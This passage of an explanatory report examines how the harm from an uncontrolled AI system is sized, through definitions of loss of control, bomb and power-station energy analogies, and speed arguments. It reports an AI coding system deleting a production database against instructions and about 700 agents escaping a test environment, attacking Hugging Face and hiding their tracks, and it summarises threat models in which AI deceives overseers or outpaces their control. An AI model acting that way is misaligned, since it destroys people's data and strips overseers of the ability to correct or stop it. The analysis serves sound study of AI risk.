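# Analogies and metrics for sizing the potential harm from an uncontrolled AI system

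## What it means to size the harm from an uncontrolled AI system

An uncontrolled AI system is one that acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it and that they cannot promptly correct or stop. Researchers, executives and lawmakers disagree about how much harm such a system could do. There is no case of very large harm to measure, so they mostly compare the system to a bomb or a pandemic, estimate how many copies of it could run at once, or name a number of deaths or dollars and ask whether it could cause that much harm.

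In 2014 Elon Musk, who now heads the AI company xAI, made a well-known comparison when he wrote that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He pointed back to that post in September 2026, according to The Pulse of NH's *What are the top threats posed by AI*. "More dangerous" could mean that the worst thing AI might do is worse than the worst thing nuclear weapons might do, or that AI will do more harm on average, with each possible disaster weighted by how likely it is. Musk may also have meant that the harm would start faster, or that it would be harder to recover from. Harm that starts quickly isn't always hard to recover from. A faulty software update can ground flights within hours and be mostly over in a few days, while a slow poisoning of groundwater gives plenty of warning and may last for generations. Someone could therefore consistently accept Musk's claim on one of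 these four readings and reject it on the others.

Other claims about size are more specific. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI might take over the internet and do damage in the billions, according to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia hozza el a világvégét* (2026). That claim includes a unit and a rough amount but no probability. A departing Anthropic safety researcher gave a probability for the next ten years, which Tom's Hardware used in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This claim includes a period, a probability and a worst case, but it doesn't cover smaller harms.

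### What counts as losing control

Loss of control over an AI system means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Experts disagree about whether the term should apply only when people cannot regain control, and the definition used affects how large the harm appears.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes loss-of-control scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It covers systems that actively undermine control, not passive cases in which people gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions.

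The European Union sets a lower threshold in its code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code defines the risk as one of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require the loss to last. Elsewhere, the code lists difficulty of reversal and high velocity as two of six traits that contribute to a systemic risk.

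Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the code's definition with the one in the 2025 edition of the international report. They discuss an AI coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the code's definition, because nobody could reliably direct the system, but it does not under the international report's, because regaining control was simple. They also found it unclear whether the 2025 phrase "no clear path to regaining control" covers cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control resolves this by including cases where recovery is extremely costly.

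A larger case also seems to fit one definition but not the other. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped a closed-off test environment broke into the AI firm Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks, all to complete the test, as The Pulse of NH recounts. OpenAI could not reliably direct those agents, so the case meets the code's definition. But the attack was over within days, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it traced the break-in to them, so the episode seems to fall short of the international standard. That edition, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. This may well no longer be true of newer systems, but the Hugging Face break-in does not by itself refute the conclusion, which concerned a loss of control that is harder to undo.

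Other definitions vary in breadth. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that control is lost when a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much wider definition, which covers any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Definitions from older industries offer little help. Stix and colleagues looked at aviation, where loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and at car safety, where it can mean a skid that takes the car off the driver's intended path. Pilots and drivers often recover from these events.

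The definition of loss of control affects estimates of its harm because it determines which events are counted. Under the EU wording, most cases will be small, like the lost database, and the typical case will look like an expensive nuisance. The international wording includes only cases that are grave or close to it. Two people can therefore agree about every event and still give very different figures for "the harm from loss of control".

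### Severity, probability, risk, exposure and persistence

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, which depends on how many people it affects and how badly. Probability is how likely the outcome is. Risk is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. Exposure is the set of people, property and systems that the harm could reach. In everyday speech, people use "risk" for nearly all of these, which causes a lot of confusion.

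Take two invented events.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a given year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| People exposed | 10,000 | 8 billion |
| Share of them who die | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| Deaths if it happens (severity) | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths per year (risk) | 100 | 100 |

Events A and B have the same expected death toll but differ in almost every other way. Over a century, Event A would happen about ten times and kill about 10,000 people, while Event B would have about a 99.999 percent chance of not happening at all. A historian who counted the deaths afterward would probably conclude that Event A had been the only danger.

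The estimates also differ in how well anyone can check them. If Event A really has a 1 in 5 chance of happening each year, a few decades of records will show it. No record of any practical length could distinguish a 1 in 10 million chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, yet that change would raise Event B's expected toll from 100 deaths a year to 10,000. If the probability is unknown, the expected toll is unknown too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treats loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

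Expected deaths are easy to misread even when someone supplies a probability. A 10 percent chance that all 8 billion people die comes to 800 million expected deaths, but the researcher's claim describes an event that either kills everyone or does not happen. It would therefore be misleading to equate the claim with eight or more pandemics like the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). The expected figure may help someone decide how much to spend on prevention, but it does not describe what would occur.

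Some researchers think risks with equal expected deaths can deserve unequal concern, and would give priority to preventing unlikely disasters of the greatest severity. As Grey and Segerie present it, the reason is that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe (one from which it never recovers its potential) and install better safeguards next time. This reason has some force, because ten occurrences of Event A give people ten chances to improve their defences. But a large enough severity makes almost any probability look alarming, including an invented one. People who reason this way need to argue for the probability as well as the stakes, and they usually argue for the stakes at much greater length.

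Exposure deserves its own line in the table because people can often change it without changing the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of a system's surroundings that affect how severe a loss of control could be: how critical the systems it works with are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what its operators authorise it to do. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology made the same point about the Hugging Face agents, telling ABC News that vague instructions might next time send a swarm against hospitals. That swarm could have the same number of agents with the same skill, and only its targets would differ.

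Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt or reverse a course of harm once it has begun. Stix and colleagues, who sort loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence, say that interruption requires both keeping the AI system from taking further harmful actions and halting any process it has already started. Switching off a system that has released a pathogen achieves only the first. They compare the harm to a row of falling dominoes. Interruption means stopping the cascade partway, while reversal means standing the fallen pieces up again, which can fail even when interruption succeeds.

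The longer a harm persists, the more severe it usually is. If an event kills 100 people a day for ten days, stopping it after two days saves 800 lives. But a death count can miss differences in persistence. Two accidents that each kill 1,000 people would rank as equal, even if one is over by evening and the other leaves a city without safe water for years.

### Why people measure something else

There are records of small harms from AI systems. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, from car crashes to biased hiring. The harms that most worry people are far larger than any on record. No AI system has killed a billion people, and if one killed everybody, no one would be left to record it.

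Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which had enough detail to estimate economic impact. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over its approach to AI development, as saying in September 2026, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." It also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and thinks they appeal to the leading AI companies because they help with recruitment. He may be right about recruitment, but an argument that helps a company recruit can still be sound. The scenarios' lack of detail is a more serious objection, because it prevents readers from checking how the harm would come about.

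Nobody can measure the harm from an uncontrolled AI system, so people use proxies, which are quantities they can measure instead. Money is a common proxy. Stix and colleagues use economic impact to represent both severity and persistence because they reason that worse and longer disasters cost more, though they acknowledge that it may not be a perfect choice. Speed, number of copies and electricity use are also proxies, but they are less directly related to the harm than money is.

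A scale analogy is looser and need not contain a number. It conveys how large a harm could be by comparing it to something whose size is familiar, as Musk did with nuclear weapons. Researchers disagree about whether such analogies inform people or mislead them. A severity scale ranks outcomes, and Grey and Segerie's runs from individual and local harm through catastrophe to existential catastrophe. A threshold is a single cutoff with a consequence for crossing it. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security treated a flood or an earthquake as a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses. A flood that costs $200 million and one that costs $200 billion both pass that test, so passing it reveals very little about the size of the loss. People can easily mistake a threshold for a forecast because both are expressed as a number of deaths or dollars.

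### Four questions to put to a comparison

1. Which quantity does it track? A comparison with nuclear weapons might concern explosive energy, deaths, or the speed of an attack. These do not rise and fall together, and a speaker who begins with one may finish with another.

2. How does that quantity turn into harm? The link to harm is the chain of causal steps between the thing compared and the damage. An explosion needs few steps to hurt the people near it. A fast or numerous AI system needs a good many more, starting with some access to the world.

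3. Where does the link break? RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in command and control systems. As the Los Angeles Times reports, they added that this could change if AI models entered the chain of decision or gained unauthorised access. A good answer names the step that fails today and what would repair it.

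4. What ordinary thing has the same number? The agents that attacked Hugging Face numbered about 700 and exchanged thousands of messages. A company with 700 employees does as much on a quiet weekday, and nobody thinks it dangerous on that account. If the agents were alarming, the reason has to lie in what they did with the messages.

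## Energy comparisons with bombs and power stations

The largest data centres for training and running AI models now use about as much electricity as a city. Some people have expressed this electricity use as a number of atomic bombs, because a bomb is the best-known object associated with an energy figure.

These comparisons often confuse energy with power. Energy is an amount, measured in units such as joules or watt-hours. Power is the rate at which something uses or releases energy, measured in watts. A machine that draws one gigawatt (a billion watts) uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy in an hour and 24 GWh in a day.

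A bomb's energy is usually measured in TNT equivalent. Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon* explains that a bomb's yield is the quantity of TNT that would release the same energy, so a one-kiloton bomb matches 1,000 tons of TNT. That is about 1.16 GWh. TNT holds fairly little energy for its weight, and a ton of sugar releases about four times as much when it burns. TNT is dangerous because it releases its energy in a tiny fraction of a second.

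### A bomb's worth of heat every day

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses ends up as heat. In *Let's not compare data center heat exhaust to nuclear bombs* (2026), Andy Masley calculated that a one-gigawatt data centre gives off 24 GWh of heat a day. He puts the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 1945, at 27 GWh. Masley is writing about waste heat, not the risks of AI, but his example is useful here for testing whether energy is a good measure of potential harm.

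His figure for Trinity is reasonable. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) gives the official yield as 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 kilotons from 1963. It also reports that Los Alamos chemists have since reanalysed glass from the melted desert floor and estimated 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. These yields equal roughly 22, 24 and 29 GWh, and the data centre's daily heat is within 20 percent of each.

The bomb's power was far greater than the data centre's. The bomb released its energy in under a second, while the data centre takes the 86,400 seconds of a day, so Masley describes the bomb's heat as at least 86,000 times as concentrated. That figure understates the difference, because it counts only concentration in time, and the bomb's energy also started out in a much smaller space. Masley compares the effect to a magnifying glass, which can start a fire by focusing sunlight onto about one ten-thousandth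 of the area it would otherwise warm.

He then applied the bomb unit to some things that nobody fears. The table gives his energy figures and converts each into Trinity tests.

| Source of heat | Energy (GWh) | Trinity tests, at 27 GWh each |
|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt data centre, one day | 24 | 0.9 |
| All human energy use in Washington, DC, one day | 65 | 2.4 |
| Sunlight reaching Washington's surfaces, one day | 750 | 28 |
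| One inch of rain over Washington | 2,740 | 101 |

The rain figure is the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into an inch of rain. A forecaster could correctly warn Washington of heat equal to a hundred nuclear explosions when only ordinary rain was coming.

Masley was answering a claim about a huge data centre proposed for Box Elder County, Utah. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, calculated that the data centre would give off 23 atomic bombs' worth of heat every day. According to New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah*, he chose the analogy after struggling to explain the project's scale to colleagues and the public. Masley accepts the estimate for the site at its largest possible size. The data centre itself would give off 9 gigawatts and the gas turbines powering it another 7, which adds up to 384 GWh a day. Divided by 23, that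 is 16.7 GWh per bomb, about the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb.

The choice of bomb can make the same data centre look terrifying or trivial. The Hiroshima bomb was small compared with many later ones. The largest bomb ever tested had a yield of about 50,000 kilotons. Each day, the Utah site would emit about 1/150 of that energy, and a one-gigawatt data centre about 1/2,400. Masley considers the 1/150 figure just as correct as the figure of 23 Hiroshima bombs, and also deceptive.

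Masley instead connects the heat to harm by estimating how much it would warm the air. Studies of cities suggest that air warms by roughly 0.025 °C for each watt of human energy use per square metre. By that rule, Washington's energy use warms the city by about 0.4 °C, and the Utah site would warm the air over its own land by about 2.4 °C. Masley admits that he is extending the rule naively, and a desert valley may well behave differently from a city. But people can check a prediction in degrees with a thermometer, and a neighbouring farmer can work out what it would mean for crops. Davies was right that the site would release a lot of heat, but describing it in bombs also suggested an explosion that would not happen.

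### Why energy is a rough guide even to bombs

Much of a nuclear bomb's damage comes from its blast wave. Analysts describe the strength of the wave by its overpressure, which is how far it raises the air pressure above normal. According to *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a standard US government handbook, the distance at which a given overpressure occurs grows with the cube root of the yield, as long as the height of the explosion grows in the same proportion:

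radius ∝ yield^(1/3), and therefore area ∝ yield^(2/3)

The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume. Doubling the radius fills eight times the volume, which takes eight times the energy. But a city is spread over the ground, so area matters more than volume. Doubling the radius only quadruples the area, so a bomb with eight times the yield destroys about four times the area.

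Smaller warheads are more destructive for their energy, so military analysts use equivalent megatons, the yield in megatons raised to the power of two-thirds. In Atomic Archive's example, a one-megaton bomb destroys 80 square miles, while eight 125-kiloton bombs with the same total energy destroy 160. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025) uses equivalent megatons to compare countries' arsenals.

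The correction is large for the bombs in Masley's example. The biggest bomb ever tested had about 3,300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but by the cube-root rule its blast would reach only 15 times as far and cover about 220 times the area. Davies's figure of 23 bombs is ambiguous for the same reason. Twenty-three Hiroshima bombs dropped far apart would destroy 23 times the area of one, a single bomb with their combined yield would destroy about eight times the area, and the same energy released as warm air over a day would destroy nothing.

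Yield, like any energy figure, also leaves out how many people are exposed. Trinity released more energy than the Hiroshima bomb, which Our World in Data puts at 15 kilotons, but Trinity's blast killed nobody because it went off in a desert, while the Hiroshima bomb went off over a city and killed tens of thousands of people. Yield is also a poor measure of how long the harm lasts. About 10 percent of a fission bomb's energy is released as delayed radiation, mostly from fallout, and this small share can keep land dangerous long after the fires are out.

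### The argument from energy to AI harm

Someone who hears that an AI system runs on an atomic bomb's worth of energy a day may conclude that it is about as dangerous as an atomic bomb. Few people would defend this reasoning if they saw it written out:

1. The largest AI data centres use about as much energy in a day as a small atomic bomb releases.
2. Anything that uses as much energy as a bomb releases can do as much damage as that bomb.
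3. Therefore, an AI system running in one of these data centres can do as much damage as an atomic bomb.

The first premise is true. The second is false, and the people of Washington are a daily counterexample. Limiting the second premise to things that release their energy all at once in a small space would make it far more plausible, but it would then no longer apply to data centres. A data centre sheds heat about as fast as it draws power, so it has no day's supply of energy stored up to explode.

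The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but a computer does damage through what its outputs set in motion, not through the heat it gives off. In December 2015, attackers took remote control of circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect parts of a grid, at three regional power companies in Ukraine. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The outage lasted up to six hours in some areas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*. People sent those commands, but a breaker would respond in the same way to an AI system with the same access.

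The attackers' own energy use had little bearing on the size of the outage, as some invented but plausible numbers illustrate. Suppose their computers used one kilowatt-hour in total that day, and each customer lost half a kilowatt of power for three hours. The customers would have gone without about 340,000 kilowatt-hours, 340,000 times what the attackers used. The ratio would have been far smaller if the attackers had caused the same outage from a gigawatt data centre.

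The attackers did not need to supply energy on the scale of the grid, because they could trigger a change in a system that already had it. Dropping a match in a dry forest is similar, since the trees supply nearly all the heat. Manhattan Project physicists worried about a trigger of this kind when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

The size of triggered harm depends on what the command can reach, which safeguards stand in the way and how quickly people can repair the damage. If energy belongs in the estimate at all, the relevant energy is stored in the target, for example in the water behind a dam. Even that figure would miss many harms, since an AI system that altered drug doses in hospital records could kill many people without releasing significant energy.

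### When a data centre acts like a power station

A data centre's electricity use is a good measure of one kind of harm, which is disruption to the power grid. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment. If a large user suddenly disconnects, supply exceeds demand and the grid's frequency rises.

On July 22, 2026, after a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, numerous data centres switched to their backup supplies and roughly 3,000 megawatts of demand left the grid, according to Mark Henry in *Large Load Risk*. PJM, which operates the grid there, called it the largest event of its kind in its territory and said it brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. Two earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 megawatts.

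The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, has compared a sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand to a large nuclear plant suddenly coming online, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. By that measure, the July event was like two large plants coming online at once. This is a much better comparison than the one with bombs, because losing demand unbalances the grid in the same way as gaining the same amount of supply. It also uses the right quantity, which is power. The demand missing over those nine minutes adds up to about 450 megawatt-hours of energy, or one-sixtieth of a Trinity test, but that total would not help a grid operator.

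Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres in Virginia were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. No AI system had misbehaved. NERC had already told grid companies to act on such risks in its May alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that they generally lacked adequate procedures for large loads. An uncontrolled AI system might cause a similar disturbance if it could switch many data centres off the grid together, but it would need access to the controls at those sites, which it would not get just by drawing a lot of power.

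### What electricity does track

A more careful argument would link energy to harm through computation. More electricity allows more computation, which allows more capable or more numerous AI systems, which could do more harm. Each step is plausible, but the link between energy and harm weakens along the chain.

Electricity limits how much computation a site can do. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres by their IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site that Epoch AI expects, Microsoft's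 Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, about a quarter of the 9 gigawatts proposed for Utah.

These are estimates of what the sites could draw, and actual use may be lower. Epoch AI says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so New Carlisle could plausibly be between 740 and 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the top three could be wrong. The figures also leave out cooling and other overheads, for which Epoch AI typically adds about 20 percent at Amazon's sites. With those overheads included, New Carlisle at full capacity would release about 30 GWh of heat a day, slightly more energy than the Trinity test released, without devastating northern Indiana.

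Chips keep improving, so a gigawatt supports more computation now than it did two years ago. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, partly because sites are bigger and partly because chips are better. Estimating what an AI system could do from the computation available is harder than estimating computation from power, because one site may serve thousands of customers at once and the number of copies of a model it could run depends on the model. Electricity also limits what machines can do in the physical world, since a pump or a robot arm needs more power to move faster, however fast its software runs.

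Power use is a better guide to how visible a site is. Epoch AI finds large data centres through company announcements, permits and satellite images, and sometimes uses drones or thermal cameras. When it does not know which chips a site contains, it may estimate the IT power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Waste heat is therefore evidence of how much computing is going on. Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, and it warns that smaller ones are harder to find and may add up to a significant total.

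A large site also needs a steady supply of electricity, though not necessarily from the grid. The Virginia data centres had backup supplies, and the Utah site would have its own gas turbines. Cutting the grid connection might not stop the computers at either place, at least not immediately.

### Electricity as a lever for oversight

Because large sites are visible and need so much power, some people think that governments could use the electricity supply to oversee AI. A substation is much harder to move than a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a company can copy to another country over the internet. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, permits and usually a grid connection, and utilities and regulators already decide who gets these and on what terms. They could require a developer to disclose what kinds of AI systems a site will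 run and who can use them, or to prove that its emergency shutdown works. Grid engineers wouldn't have to judge whether a model was safe, because they could refuse to connect a site until a competent authority had approved it, much as utilities wait for an electrical inspection before they connect a new building.

Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity utility, already charges cryptocurrency miners a separate rate and can make them cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. This rule is meant to help manage the grid, but a similar one could let a government interrupt an AI data centre in an emergency. An uncontrolled AI system that still depended on a few known sites would then have to keep their power on as well as evade its operators' software controls, which would give people more chances to notice it and step in.

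Private generation weakens this means of control, and regulators would have to extend their rules to gas turbines and backup supplies to restore some of it. Scattered hardware is a more basic problem. Training one of the most advanced models takes far more computing power than running a finished one. Suppose a model can run on one server that draws 10 kilowatts, about as much as several homes. A thousand such servers would draw 10 megawatts, a tenth of the size at which Epoch AI usually starts tracking a site, and they could be in a thousand different buildings.

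Control over the electricity supply would still limit how far such a system could grow. A million of the same servers would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the whole Utah project, and utilities would probably notice that much new demand even if it were spread over several countries. But attackers opened the Ukrainian breakers with far less computing power, and a utility would have trouble detecting a single 10-kilowatt server from its electricity use, which is less than a restaurant's.

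## Speed comparisons and what faster thinking adds

An AI system could think faster than the people trying to stop it, even on a server that uses too little power for a utility to notice. Some researchers see this speed as a strong reason to expect great harm from an uncontrolled AI system, because it could plan and act before anyone responded. They estimate that it could think from about 50 times to many millions of times faster than people. The largest estimates are based on the switching speed of computer parts, not on the observed performance of AI systems.

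### People as slow as plants

People often ask Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, for a single story of how AI could go wrong. When he gives one, he finds that they think of a way to prevent that particular disaster and stop worrying. He therefore prefers to start with a claim about speed, which applies to many stories. Transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip, can fire about ten million times faster than brain cells. Critch infers that digital minds may eventually run ten million times faster than human ones, and that people would then look like plants or rocks to them.

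Critch illustrates this with a slow-motion video of people on a station platform, and he reports that it prompts listeners to think of dangers themselves. He gives the slowdown as around 100 times, but one viewer calculated from the frame rates that it was probably closer to 26 times. If anything, the lower figure strengthens his point, because the people in the video barely move. At a slowdown of ten million times, a two-minute video would show 12 microseconds of life on the platform. If a person took five seconds to ask an AI system running at that speed to stop what it was doing, the delay would be equivalent to 19 months for the system.

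The argument has four steps:

1. Transistors switch about ten million times faster than neurons fire.
2. AI systems could therefore come to think about ten million times faster than people.
3. To such systems, people would be almost motionless.
4. People show little regard for plants and insects, so a civilisation of such systems might show as little regard for people, and destroy them.

The last step needs a premise about motives, which a difference in speed doesn't establish. People both clear forests and plant them, and their choice doesn't depend on how slowly trees move. The analogy works better as a point about defence, since a tree can do nothing to stop a chainsaw. But the faster side may not always win, as gardeners find when they try to get rid of bindweed.

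### Why switching speed is not thinking speed

The ten-million figure comes from dividing a typical clock rate for a chip, 1 gigahertz or a billion cycles a second, by a fast firing rate for a neuron, 100 hertz:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000

Both inputs are reasonable. The trouble is that one cycle of a chip accomplishes very little. Ege Erdil worked through the delays in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from the time when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it needs to know each token before it can work out the next. On the A100, an earlier Nvidia chip, reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation in a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. A large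 model might do 200 of these multiplications in a row for each token:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

A one-gigahertz clock ticks 20 million times in the 20 milliseconds the model takes to produce one token, which more than cancels Critch's factor of ten million.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more cautious version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 sequential transistor operations. A billion operations a second would then do the work of a million spikes a second, which is still 10,000 times the neuron's rate. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, they explain that they are using existing transistors to put a lower bound on how fast human-style thinking could in principle run, not predicting how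 many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take.

This claim can be true even if Erdil's calculation is right, because he was describing how current chips run current models. The two sides disagree about how many steps of a thought have to happen in sequence, and how closely anyone could design a machine around those steps. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run around a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, such a machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil thought this quite speculative, partly because signals cannot cross a very large chip faster than light. The engineer did not expect anyone to build it, since slower machines that share their circuits among many tasks would be more profitable for the same amount of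 silicon. So the transistor argument gives some reason to think physics allows very fast minds, but hardly any to expect that the first uncontrolled AI system will be one.

### How fast current models are

Some hardware already exceeds Erdil's 50 tokens a second. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering a few customers an "Ultrafast" version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips. It produces up to 750 tokens a second and runs up to 14 times faster than the standard service, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026). Writing for Cerebras, Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports that it is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5 and five times as fast as Opus 4.8 in its fast mode. All of these are best-case figures from companies with a commercial interest in the service.

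*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) puts human conversation at about 100 to 300 words a minute. The discussion of Erdil's essay equates 50 tokens with roughly 20 words. The table uses that conversion, and its three slower speeds are calculated from the companies' ratios.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of conversation speed |
|---|---|---|---|
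| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 1,300 | 4 to 13 |
| Fable 5 | 68 | 1,600 | 5 to 16 |
| Opus 4.8, fast mode | 150 | 3,600 | 12 to 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 18,000 | 60 to 180 |

Converting at three-quarters of a word per token would nearly double the last two columns. With either conversion, the fastest of these services produces language roughly 100 times faster than people talk, so the ten-million figure is too high by a factor of about 100,000. Erdil's conclusion that models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense now looks too strong.

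Words per minute is a crude measure of thought. People think many things they never say, while many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, some of it useless. The time a model takes to finish a task is more informative. OpenAI says that research teams that would normally start experiments overnight and read the results in the morning could instead complete several rounds in a working day. If they completed four rounds a day instead of one, their work would move four times faster, although the model itself is up to 14 times faster.

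Small gains in speed add up when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. The agent plans, acts, checks and corrects, and each call to the model has to wait for the one before (Journal du Net, *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse*, 2026). Anthropic charges extra for a mode that produces tokens 2.5 times faster.

Speed depends as much on the hardware as on the model. If someone stole the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol and ran them on ordinary AI servers, the copy would probably run at about the standard speed. An uncontrolled AI system that moved from specialised chips to whatever computers it could find might lose most of its speed.

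### Aliens and a slow chief executive

Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024) animates a short story that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. Humanity plays the part of the AI system, and its overseers are aliens who run our universe as a simulation. The aliens send messages by making stars flicker, one bit per second. Each picture takes about a month and a half to arrive, and ten years pass before the next one. People use the time to work out the physics of the aliens' universe. Much later, humans learn to reply, and they pretend to be stupid while they talk their way onto the aliens' internet. They then trick an alien into mixing the contents of some vials that arrive by post, which produces the first of a series of tiny machines.

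All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans in the story, so the humans live about 60 billion times faster than their overseers. This ratio is about 6,000 times the one Critch proposes.

Yudkowsky claims that a narrow channel and total physical control may not protect overseers who cannot tell what is going on. The aliens never use their power because they never suspect anything. He also claims that good thinkers need surprisingly little data. In his view, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any person, might think of general relativity after watching three frames of a falling apple. He accepts that no amount of thought can extract information that the data do not contain. One reader objected that a film of a falling rock would reveal little about the psychology of whoever was holding the camera.

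It's hard to say how much of humanity's victory in the story comes from speed, because the people are also cleverer than the aliens and very numerous. They cooperate for half a billion years without anyone revealing the plan, which may be the least plausible part of the story.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, uses a much smaller gap. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he wrote that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. In his later paper *Control Inversion*, he imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through nearly 17 days. If each decision needs ten minutes of the chief executive's attention, the staff wait more than eight hours for every answer. Even if the chief executive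 does nothing else all day, the staff get about one decision per day of their own time.

Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 435* that the staff then find well-meaning ways to work around their boss, because otherwise the company could not function. Power gradually moves to the people who can act in time. Clark calls this "quite persuasive".

In Yudkowsky's story, the overseers lose control because they are deliberately deceived, but Aguirre's account does not depend on deception. He argues that even if developers could make a superintelligence share human goals perfectly, the gap in speed and complexity would make human control impossible or meaningless. He defines control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The *International AI Safety Report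 2026* excludes passive cases from loss of control, so a gradual handover of the kind Clark describes would not count, but it could still remove most of these abilities.

A 50-fold speed gap is close to what the fastest AI services already achieve in producing text, so Aguirre's analogy is not physically absurd. Its weak point is the assumption that the chief executive must oversee the company by answering questions one at a time. Company boards typically meet only a few times a year, yet they exercise some control by setting spending limits in advance and hiring auditors to check the accounts. But the auditors work at the same speed as the company, so the AI equivalent would be fast AI systems monitoring other fast AI systems. That helps only if people have good reason to trust the systems doing the monitoring.

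### Four things "faster" can mean

Speed involves at least four quantities, though the comparisons so far treat it as a single quantity. An AI system can be far ahead of people on one of the four and behind on another.

| Quantity | What it measures | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | The delay between an event and the start of a response | Sensors, networks and the wait for a model's first token |
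| Serial thinking speed | How quickly one line of thought advances when each step depends on the last | Chips, memory and the design of the model |
| Total work per day | Everything that all the copies of a system finish in a day | The number of chips, and how well the work divides |
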